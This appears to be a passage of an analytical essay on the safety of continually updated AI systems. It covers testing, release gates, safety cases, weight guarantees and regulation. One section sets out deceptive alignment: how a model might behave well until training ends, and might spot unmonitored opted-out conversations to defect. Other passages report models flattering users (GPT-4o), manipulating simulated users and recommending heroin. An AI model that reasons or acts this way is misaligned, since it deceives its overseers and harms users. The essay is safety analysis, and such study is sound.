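Some harms can't be offset in a running total. Extra clicks on Tuesday can make up for lost clicks on Monday, but a thousand satisfied users don't make up for the harm to someone who stopped taking essential medication because of a chatbot's advice. A bound at every step is more appropriate here, though it usually applies to an option's average result and still allows a probability δ of failure. It seems better to forbid options that risk such harm than to explore them carefully.

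Averages can also hide harm to a minority even when the exploration budget is zero. Suppose a new page raises the click rate from 10% to 11% for 95% of people and lowers it to zero for the rest. The average rises to 10.45%, so the page passes. A developer could set a separate limit for each group, but a group with 2% of the traffic would take fifty times as long as the whole site to supply the same amount of data. The developer would also have to know which groups to check. In the simulated therapy experiments described earlier, the model identified vulnerable users from cues that nobody had labelled.

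Refusing to explore can also be unsafe. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that a frozen policy gets worse as the world changes, which carries its own risks. One of its examples is Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, which has learned from live results since 2021. Lyft tested the system by switching between policies in service, and reported faster pickups and over $30 million a year in extra revenue. This is a favourable case for exploration because a poor match delays someone by a few minutes and shows up almost immediately. The paper limits its argument to systems whose reward is available after deployment and can be trusted, so it doesn't cover many of the harms above.

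### Did the users agree to it?

People in the Oralytics trial had joined a clinical study, but most users of a website don't know that they are in an experiment. This became a public controversy in 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had experimented on 689,003 people by leaving some positive posts out of some feeds and some negative posts out of others. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote.

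The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After widespread criticism, the journal published an expression of concern that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The tiny average effect is some defence, but people who were already depressed might have reacted more strongly.

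Defenders of such experiments point out that Facebook's ordinary algorithm was already choosing posts, with unknown effects on people's moods. If a company may give everyone version A or everyone version B, it seems odd to object when the company compares the two. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that people often rated a test of two policies as inappropriate even when they would have accepted either policy, untested, for everybody.

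That argument works well for comparing two headlines that an editor would be happy to publish. It is weaker when the company has a specific reason to think one version might hurt people, as Facebook did when it tested whether its feed could spread negative feelings. The company then knows about a risk that its users don't know about and have no chance to refuse.

Update loops make consent harder because nobody can describe the options in advance. A patient can agree to receive between 28 and 112 messages about brushing, but a user of a chatbot that retrains every few hours would be agreeing to behaviour that the developer hasn't seen yet. Asking permission for each release would be impractical, but a company could ask people to agree to limits on what the system may vary and which outcomes it may try to influence. It could also offer a version that doesn't experiment on them, though that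 version would still depend on experiments on other users.

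## Which safety arguments about a fixed model survive continual updating?

A safety argument about a fixed model is easier to check when it is written as a list of premises, because continual updating usually undermines one premise more than the others. The lists below show that premise in italics.

### The tested model is the deployed model

1. Testers examined a checkpoint and found that it rarely causes a certain harm.
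2. *Users get the same checkpoint.*
3. Users' requests resemble the test requests.

Conclusion: users will rarely suffer that harm.

Much of AI governance relies on this argument. Goemans and colleagues call the approach model-level governance, meaning precautions based on what a particular model can do. They say it works only as well as developers can find and limit dangerous abilities before release. An update loop can create new abilities after release.

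One repair would be to limit how much each update can change the model. Suppose tests show a harm rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and engineers can guarantee that no update raises it by more than 1 in 100,000. The rate could still double after ten updates, which would take about two days on the five-hour cycle of Cursor's Composer model. Such a guarantee would also be hard to get, since some of Kongsilp's small shopping models lost nearly all their ability after one night's training on one to three bad examples.

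A more practical fix is to test every version. Ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent test requests with no failures (0.9999<sup>30,000</sup> ≈ 0.05). For Composer, that would be about 144,000 requests a day. A computer can run that many, but the tests also have to detect the harm, and none of the offline tests that OpenAI used to approve GPT-4o measured flattery. Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring models after deployment, which can catch harms the tests miss, but only after users have encountered them.

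A good test record is also some evidence about future versions. If 100 versions in a row have passed and the training process hasn't changed, the chance that the next one is bad is probably below 3%. But at nearly five releases a day, 3% would still mean about one bad version a week. The argument therefore holds for one version at a time, and each release needs its own test result.

### The model does no internal search

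1. A system steers the world towards an outcome only if it searches through possible actions for ones that lead there.
2. The checkpoint does no such search.
3. *The checkpoint alone determines what users get.*

Conclusion: the system won't steer its users anywhere.

The news site's hourly table is a counterexample, because the job that refits it keeps moving the site towards whatever gets clicks. Premise 1 is doubtful even for a fixed model. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal search, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to push coherently towards an objective.

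The fix is to examine the training loop as well as the checkpoint. In one respect, the loop is easier to examine than a network, because engineers can read its written reward. A close reading of Composer's original reward might have revealed that asking a question scored better than making a risky edit. But a loop can also reinforce behaviour that does not appear in the written reward, such as Composer's invalid tool calls.

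Finding no search in the checkpoint is still useful, because the training loop alone will struggle to find a plan whose early steps all score badly. The loop can reinforce only what the model already does occasionally, and only after feedback arrives. But it can find harmful behaviour if every small step towards it scores a little better, as when Williams and colleagues' therapy model went from mild encouragement to recommending heroin. Further training might also produce a network that does search, so the argument can fail for the system even if it is right about today's checkpoint.

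### Training is separate from deployment

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that highly capable AI doesn't have to be a single agent that improves itself. It could consist of many services with limited jobs, including services that develop other services. One of his examples is translation. A translation system could know a great deal about history and psychology and still do nothing except turn one text into another. His argument runs roughly as follows:

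1. A learning algorithm improves a product according to some measure, but the product doesn't contain the algorithm.
2. The product performs bounded tasks, such as translating a document, and doesn't need any goals beyond them.
3. *What the product does in use doesn't change what the learning algorithm produces next, unless developers decide that it should.*

Conclusion: the product doesn't inherit the learner's drive to improve.

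Drexler expects developers to keep updating products with data pooled from deployed systems, so that self-driving cars, for example, can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. Composer fits part of his description, because each checkpoint stays fixed for about five hours while a separate process trains the next. But Drexler also says that separating development from use can protect models of human approval from "perverse feedback loops", and an automatic update loop removes much of that protection.

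Suppose a translation service retrains on whether customers accept its work. The customers can't read the original, so they judge a translation by how smoothly it reads. They accept 80% of translations that are accurate but awkward, and 90% of those that read well but get a clause wrong. Updates will favour the smooth, inaccurate translations. Each checkpoint still only translates documents, but over successive updates the service's translations become less accurate as customers accept more of them.

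Drexler also relies on fixed models when he argues that AI services can check each other's work. He points out that fixed functions can't negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose. If the company retrains both its translator and an automatic checker to reduce delays, the checker may become more lenient without any agreement between the two.

*Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's review of his report, still distinguishes a training process from the model it produces. Rewards guide changes to the weights, but the model need not seek rewards. The review also warns that optimizing advice for acceptance motivates manipulation, a scenario it says had not yet occurred. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 came fairly close to that scenario.

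Drexler proposes to fix this by judging advice on how well it works for people who follow it. Suppose an assistant recommends a phone plan that would save any customer $10. Plain wording persuades half the customers, and high-pressure wording persuades 95%.

| What the reward measures | Plain wording | High-pressure wording |
|---|---|---|
| Share of customers who accept | 50% | 95% |
| Average saving across all customers | $5.00 | $9.50 |
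| Average saving among those who accept | $10.00 | $10.00 |

Only the last reward gives the assistant no reason to use pressure. A reward for real savings still encourages pressure if it counts everybody. But with the last reward, the company must wait to see what people save, and an assistant could raise the average by discouraging customers who would save only a little. Drexler also expects that competition may favour systems with "perversely appealing messages" anyway.

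The argument partly survives. Repeatedly improving a checkpoint doesn't imply that it aims to improve itself. But the system can still push towards higher scores on the training measure through its effects on users, unless people select what it learns from using a standard that isn't part of the feedback.

### The learner is short-sighted

1. Training credits each action only with its immediate reward.
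2. Influencing a user pays off only later.
3. *No other process selects versions by results that include those later effects.*

Conclusion: training gives the system no reason to influence its users.

An update loop makes the last premise harder to defend because a person or a script has to choose which versions to keep. Krueger and colleagues' outer loops undid short-sightedness through this kind of selection, and a month-long A/B test could do the same. A company can weaken the effect by randomly reassigning users each day and by not carrying the winning version's weights forward.

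Users and successive versions of a model can also change each other without an outer loop, as in the viewing-time example. No update is rewarded for changing users, but each one responds to users whom an earlier version changed. A frozen model can also change its users, but it can't then adapt to the change.

Influence often brings a chatbot immediate reward, contrary to the argument's premise that the reward comes only later. Flattery can get a thumbs-up within the same conversation, and Williams and colleagues' models learned to manipulate simulated users in conversations of only one or two steps. So the argument holds only against strategies that give up reward now for more later, and only if the company controls how it selects versions.

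### What if a deceptive model expects updates to continue?

Updating also affects an important argument for worrying about fixed models. Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a model has a different objective from the one in training but behaves well so that training won't change it. Their account has three conditions:

1. The model's objective extends across updates, so the behaviour of later versions matters to it.
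2. The model can work out what training rewards.
3. *The model expects the threat of modification to end*, either because training stops or because of something the model does.

Conclusion: the model may behave well until the threat ends and then pursue its own objective.

The paper illustrates this with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five trips, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first trip, training makes it go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two trips, it can go to B on the other three.

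If training continues after every trip, the robot can reach B only once before training corrects it, so it gains nothing by waiting. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a model that doesn't expect the threat to end will either always defect (pursue its own objective) or never defect. This is encouraging because testers have a good chance of noticing a model that defects from the start.

The same thing happens if the robot can't tell which trip it is on and goes to B with probability p each time. With training after the first two trips only, its expected number of visits to B is

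p + (1 − p)p + (1 − p)² × 3p

The expected number is highest when p is 5/9, or about 56%, although Hubinger and colleagues give a figure of about 61%. The robot does best by gambling that training is over. With training after every trip, the expected number is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>5</sup>. This is highest when p is 1, so the robot does best by going to B straight away.

This reassurance depends on every visit to B being equally valuable. If a visit on the fourth trip were worth a hundred ordinary ones, the robot would do best to go to A three times and then to B, even if training corrected it immediately afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they say that a deceptive model needs only some way of gaining more by defecting later. A model that works for years with growing access to money or computers might get such an opportunity, whether or not updates ever end.

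The model's expectations could also be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues note that a reasonable reasoner always gives some probability to the pressure stopping one day, and companies do discontinue products. The threat also may not cover every conversation, since ChatGPT users can opt out of letting OpenAI train on their chats. A model that could recognize these users could identify conversations that would not lead directly to an update.

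An update loop could make the other two conditions easier to meet. Hubinger and colleagues think an objective that extends across updates is most likely to arise when good performance requires planning across episodes, and a loop that rewards long-term engagement nearly requires such planning. A deployed model may also read about how its developer trains it, and it has some influence over that training because its answers affect people's ratings.

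Further updates may not correct a hidden objective. If a deceptive model always does what training rewards, its real objective has almost no effect on its outputs, so training has little to act on. Hubinger and colleagues call this crystallization. If the model sometimes fails to do what training rewards, later updates may correct its objective, but they may instead improve its planning until it stops making detectable mistakes.

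Hubinger and colleagues called this analysis speculative. If they are right about the conditions, continual updating removes one reason for a deceptive model to wait but leaves others. The best fix is to ensure that no single action is worth waiting for.

### When does updating make a system safer?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, starts from a similar condition in his essay *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. What matters is average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. His argument for updating is then:

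1. No small number of decisions can do serious harm.
2. The reward signal measures what we want.
3. *The system keeps retraining on the situations it actually meets.*

Conclusion: training corrects errors before they add up to much.

One safety argument relies on continual updating. Developers of a fixed model have to anticipate difficult situations before release, but a system that keeps learning can adapt after behaving badly in a new situation for a while.

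Christiano states the goal mathematically. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before training can respond to a result, and T the total number of decisions. The system's total shortfall, compared with a system that does what we want, should grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

With ρ and k fixed, a hundred times as many decisions raises the limit on the total shortfall only tenfold, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. The total shortfall is the sum of the differences made by replacing the system's decisions with better ones, one at a time, and online training should keep that sum small. The standard proof requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, which neural networks don't generally have. Christiano expects a similar result for neural networks if training can find a well-behaved model about as easily as a badly behaved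 one.

The benefit of faster repair can be large. Suppose a chatbot handles a million requests a day and gives harmful advice in 1 of every 10,000, or 100 times a day. With a five-hour update cycle, it would give harmful advice about 21 times before the earliest possible repair. If the next version came out six weeks later, it would do so 4,200 times.

The figure of 21 optimistically assumes that the feedback reflects the fault and that one update fixes it. If users approve and disapprove of answers about equally often, 21 extra complaints would change the approval rate by 0.01 percentage points, well within the chance error of about 0.11 points over one cycle. An A/B test that looked only at the average would miss the fault. The model might still learn from the individual complaints if they have something in common, but if only one affected user in ten complains, there would be only about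 two examples to learn from.

Updates can introduce faults as well as fix them. If 1% of updates introduced a fault like this one and the next update always removed it, a five-hour loop would cause an average of about one harm a day (4.8 updates a day × 0.01 faults per update × 21 harms per fault). That is much less harm than leaving a fault in place would cause, but more than a fixed model that never had one would cause.

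Christiano's argument doesn't apply if the harm is irreversible. If the harmful advice persuades 21 people to stop taking essential medication, correcting the chatbot five hours later may be too late for some of them. Christiano says the mathematical goal is meaningful only when ρk, the total damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. He also assumes AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people.

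The argument also fails if the feedback rewards the fault, because faster updates then make the fault worse sooner. Suppose the harmful advice is flattering and each update makes it 20% more common. Over five days, or 24 update cycles, the chatbot would cause about 8,200 harms. A frozen model with the same original fault would cause 500, and a loop that fixed the fault at the first opportunity would cause 21.

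Christiano treats finding a good objective as the main unsolved problem. He warns that even if every decision is low-stakes, things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. A commenter on his essay argues that existing techniques have since mostly solved the low-stakes problem. The GPT-4o update is evidence against this, because most flattering answers do little harm individually, yet training still pushed the model toward flattery.

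Behdin and colleagues defend updating on different grounds, giving four reasons fixed policies get worse: the system changes its own surroundings, the world changes for other reasons, people change what they want from the system, and situations arise that nobody anticipated. To show the effect of outside change, they simulated a learner that had to swing a rod upright and keep it there while the rod's joint slowly rusted. The learner performed well for 250,000 steps. Copies of its policy, saved every 30,000 steps and run without updates, got worse because they hadn't learned to push hard enough against the rust. In a version without rust, the later copies did as well as the learner.

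A frozen model may not stay safe. As the world changes, users' requests become less like the ones in the tests, so the test results become less reliable. Behdin and colleagues add that relying on people to notice the decline and step in is also risky.

But the simulated reward measures exactly what the designers want, and the simulation has no users whose opinions the learner could change. Behdin and colleagues' examples of reliable feedback include click-through rates and how often people accept suggestions. These may accurately record what people did, but they don't reliably measure what was good for them. Behdin and colleagues also want systems to decide for themselves when and how to update, although they recommend continual monitoring and a fallback policy in case something goes wrong. For a chatbot, regular updates that people review may be better than either freezing the model or letting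 it update freely.

The verdicts in the table apply to a largely automatic loop like Composer's. More of the original premises would still hold in a slower loop where people choose the training data and review each version.

| Argument | Affected premise | Best repair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results carry over to users | Users get the tested checkpoint | Test every version and monitor it in use | Holds for one version at a time |
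| A model that does no internal search won't steer the world | The checkpoint alone determines what users get | Examine the reward signal and update process too | Can be true of the checkpoint, but fails for the system |
| A product doesn't inherit the learner's drive to improve | Use doesn't affect what training produces next | Reward good results among people who accept the advice, and let people choose what the system learns from | Partly holds |
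| A short-sighted learner has no reason to influence users | No other process selects for later effects | Reassign users at random and limit what carries over between versions | Holds only for influence that costs reward now and pays off later |
| A deceptive model behaves well until the threat of modification ends | The model expects the threat to end | Make sure no single action is worth waiting for | The risk may be smaller, but it remains |
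| Updating corrects low-stakes errors before they add up | Retraining continues, which updating makes true | Block irreversible actions and check the feedback independently | Holds for reversible harms that the feedback penalizes |
| Fixed policies decay, so systems should keep learning | The system can adapt after release, which updating makes true | Use trustworthy feedback, monitoring and a fallback policy | Holds where the reward measures what people want |

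## How can a system that keeps changing be tested and regulated?

If every release needs its own test result, a regulator must either approve a great many releases or approve the process that produces them. Food inspectors face a similar problem, and they mostly inspect kitchens rather than individual meals. Approving an update loop means agreeing in advance what an update may change, which data it may learn from, which tests every version must pass and what happens when a version fails. The approval then covers versions that don't exist yet, so it is only as reliable as the controls that run at each update.

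### Engineering controls

The most basic control is to save every checkpoint that users receive, along with a record of the data and reward that produced it. This doesn't prevent harm, but it lets engineers reproduce a bad answer and find the update that introduced it. ByteDance's Monolith recommender was backed up only once a day, which would have made that difficult. Saved weights also can't reproduce a fault that depended on a user's stored memories, so each version of those memories needs to be saved too.

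A release gate is a set of tests that an updated version must pass before users get it, like the one Cursor runs on Composer. A gate catches sudden failures that it tests for, but it misses those that nobody wrote a test for, as OpenAI's checks missed GPT-4o's flattery. It can also miss a failure that it does test for if the failure develops slowly enough.

Suppose a language model writes a news site's headlines, 1% of them are misleading, and each update raises that share by 0.05 percentage points. Before release, each new version writes 10,000 headlines, and the gate rejects it if significantly more of them are misleading than for the previous version, at the 5% level. The gate would reject an update that changed nothing 5% of the time, and one of these slightly worse updates only about 10% of the time. After 100 accepted updates, 6% of the headlines are misleading. On a five-hour cycle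 like Composer's, that takes just over three weeks.

Comparing each version with the original works much better, because the small differences add up. After ten updates the share is 1.5%, and the same test would detect the rise about 94% of the time. The test stories will eventually stop resembling the news, but engineers can write new ones and run the original checkpoint on them, which is another reason to keep it. If an AI judge decides which headlines are misleading, it should also stay fixed, because a judge that retrains alongside the model could drift in the same direction.

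In a shadow release, the new version answers copies of real requests while users see only the current version's answers. This catches crashes, slow responses and odd behaviour on requests that the test writers didn't think of. A jump in the number of clarifying questions, like Composer's, could show up at this stage. But nobody reacts to a shadow answer, so the company can't tell whether it would have misled anyone. In a long conversation, the new version also writes only the next reply, after the current version has shaped the earlier exchange.

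The next step is usually a small-scale release to perhaps 1% of users. This shows how people first react and limits how many of them a bad version can reach, but it will probably miss rare harms. If a chatbot handles a million requests a day and is updated every five hours, 1% of users will send about 2,100 requests per cycle. A fault that affects 1 request in 10,000 then has an 81% chance of not appearing. The release will also miss harms that take weeks to develop and harms that users enjoy.

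Monitoring continues after the full release, so it can catch faults that appear only with many users or after several weeks. However, an alarm that compares today's figure with a recent average can miss slow drift, because the average drifts too. If complaints grow by 1% a week, an alarm set at 10% above the previous month's average will never go off, even though complaints will rise by about 68% in a year. An alarm with a fixed limit avoids this problem. A company also needs some checks that don't depend on complaints, such as experts reading a random sample of conversations.

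When monitoring finds a fault, engineers can roll the system back to an earlier checkpoint. This works well if the fault appeared suddenly and the version before it was sound. After slow drift, there may be no obvious version to go back to. When OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the March version it restored was sycophantic too. Rollback restores only the weights. The log still contains responses to the faulty version and the reward is unchanged, so the loop may learn the fault again unless engineers pause it and fix the cause. Rollback also doesn't change what users came to believe while the faulty version was running.

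The last control is a frozen comparison group, a random set of users who stay on an old version for months. It is the only one of these controls that measures the accumulated effect of the updates on people. A company that surveys 1,000 people in the group and many more outside it can usually detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations between the two in, for example, how well informed people are.

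The comparison can't detect harm that both versions cause or influence that spreads between the groups. The frozen version also goes out of date, as the frozen policy on the MSN homepage did, so the effects of its staleness can be mistaken for harm or benefit from continued learning. The company can replace the frozen version with a newer one from time to time, but each new baseline then includes the drift up to that point.

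### A safety case for each update

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, whose designs rarely change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "continuous-evolution pattern" for AI systems that keep changing.

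The main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update. Three arguments support it:

1. The update followed a formal change-control procedure, including a way to roll it back.
2. The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety benchmarks, compared with the previous version or another system.
3. Safety measurements from live use stay within limits that the developer declared beforehand.

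The developer also keeps an audit trail showing who approved the revised case, and evidence that is dated and traceable to earlier versions.

The second argument is weak if the comparison is always with the previous version, because the headline model kept passing that test. The test is also easier to pass with less testing. With 1,000 headlines instead of 10,000, the misleading share could almost double from 1% without the increase being statistically significant. Lee and colleagues use a better test in another of their patterns, where the developer must show, with a stated level of confidence, that the new system is worse by no more than a fixed margin. Testing less then makes it harder to pass. If the margin is measured from the original version, it also limits the total drift.

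The third argument's limits are fixed, so they can catch slow drift in anything the developer measures. But nobody seems to have tried the whole pattern on a system that updates itself. The paper's case study covers a government system for evaluating tenders and uses a different pattern.

Lee and colleagues also point out that many companies build on another company's model, which can change without their knowledge. These companies' safety cases may then describe an earlier version of the system.

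### Guarantees about the weights

A stronger approach is to prove that no update can break a requirement. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) does this by calculating an upper and lower limit for every weight, so that any combination of weights within the limits keeps accuracy on an earlier task above a chosen level. After each update, the method moves any weight outside its limits to the nearest permitted value. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training algorithm, so it holds even if somebody has tampered with that data.

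To find the limits, the method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If an input is 2 and its weight can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, the product is between 1.8 and 2.2. Each possible answer ends up with a range of scores. A test example counts as correct only if the right answer's lowest score is higher than every other answer's highest score. Applying the result to new examples from the same source requires a safety margin. With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

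This solves the problem of slow drift for the property it certifies, because the limits stay in place however many updates there are. But the experiments are small. One used a network with two small convolutional layers to recognize handwritten digits. Another used photographs and updated only the final part of an 18-layer network. For text, the researchers trained a single layer on top of frozen language models. On two digit tasks, training took about 43 seconds with the guarantee and 16 without it. The calculated ranges grow with the depth and width of the network, so the early layers of a large model could end up almost frozen.

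The guarantee can also prevent useful learning. In the hardest version of the digit test, the basic method reached 20% accuracy on the second pair of digits. When some examples of the second task were available in advance, the method could leave the most useful weights free to change, and accuracy rose to about 73%. Developers of a live system rarely have examples of future requests. They also need a requirement they can check on each example, which is straightforward when checking a digit's label but much harder when judging whether a chatbot's sympathy is good for someone.

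*In-Cell Learning* instead tries to keep the released file unchanged while the model learns. The file stores each weight in 4 bits, rounded to one of 16 levels. If neighbouring levels are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, any value between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so the method can move a weight from 0.30 to 0.34 and it will still round to the released value. The update is a separate file, which the operator can remove to restore the original model exactly. The method taught published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models between 83% and 99% of a set of real facts.

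This preserves the certified file, but users get the file plus the update. According to the paper, the updated model doesn't inherit the original's certified properties, and the paper does not claim that the method would satisfy a regulator. In a run of six updates, rounding the weights always recovered the right file, but the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by 13.7 points.

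The space for learning also runs out. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, each update left 78% to 85% of the space that remained before it. At 80% per update, about a quarter of the original space remains after six updates. The paper warns that a model can become unable to learn "while every check still passes".

To make more room, the operator can round the updated weights again and issue a new file, which needs its own review. The paper leaves open whether this cycle of writing and renewing can go on indefinitely. Over nine renewals, the scale of the stored weights grew by about a third and showed no sign of levelling off.

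### Approving medical devices that will change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices in advance. Manufacturers generally have to make a new submission before they significantly modify a device. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains.

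A predetermined change control plan covers the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). In February 2020, for example, the FDA authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for modifying it later.

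The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks manufacturers to compare a modified device with the version before any modifications, and to consider the modifications' combined effect. The unmodified version serves as a fixed reference, which the headline model's gate lacked.

The maker of a mealtime insulin calculator could, for instance, plan to retrain it every month, as long as low blood sugar doesn't become more common in a fixed test. Using it for a different purpose would need a new submission. The approach suits such a device because its purpose is narrow and doctors agree on what harm to measure. Writing such a plan for a general chatbot would be much harder.

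### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that the definition also covers frozen models. The Act sets specific duties for systems that keep learning, but only if they are high-risk. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education.

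Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The rule fits a system that ranks job applicants and learns only about the ones employers interview, like the bank that sees repayments only from people with loans. But it may not cover a system that makes its predictions come true by changing people, because those predictions can be unbiased, as the final one was in the viewing-time example.

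High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, and repeat it after any substantial modification. Under *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes.

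This resembles the FDA's approach, but for most of the listed uses the provider does the assessment itself. It is unclear how precisely a provider must describe a change in advance. A plan to retrain monthly and keep the error rate below a stated limit seems specific enough to check. If a plan to "improve the system using feedback" were enough, the exemption would cover almost any change.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

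Most of the update loops in earlier sections will fall outside these duties even then. Video feeds, headline tools and coding assistants aren't on the high-risk list, although a system that targets job advertisements is. The Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, whatever the type of system. But the ban refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", so it is unclear whether it covers a loop that has learned to deceive people without anyone intending it. Goemans and colleagues note that the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, which underlie many coding assistants, includes monitoring after release.

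A different law, the Digital Services Act, has special rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks from their services, including their recommenders, at least once a year. They must also act to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. For their recommenders, they must explain the main factors behind recommendations and offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user.

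A platform must do an extra assessment before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks, but a routine update would rarely qualify. A recommender that updates every minute changes about 525,600 times between annual assessments. The platform can still measure the combined effect of these changes at the annual assessment if it has kept a baseline, such as a group of users whose recommender was frozen. The feed without profiling is a poor substitute for such a group because its users chose it and may differ from everyone else.
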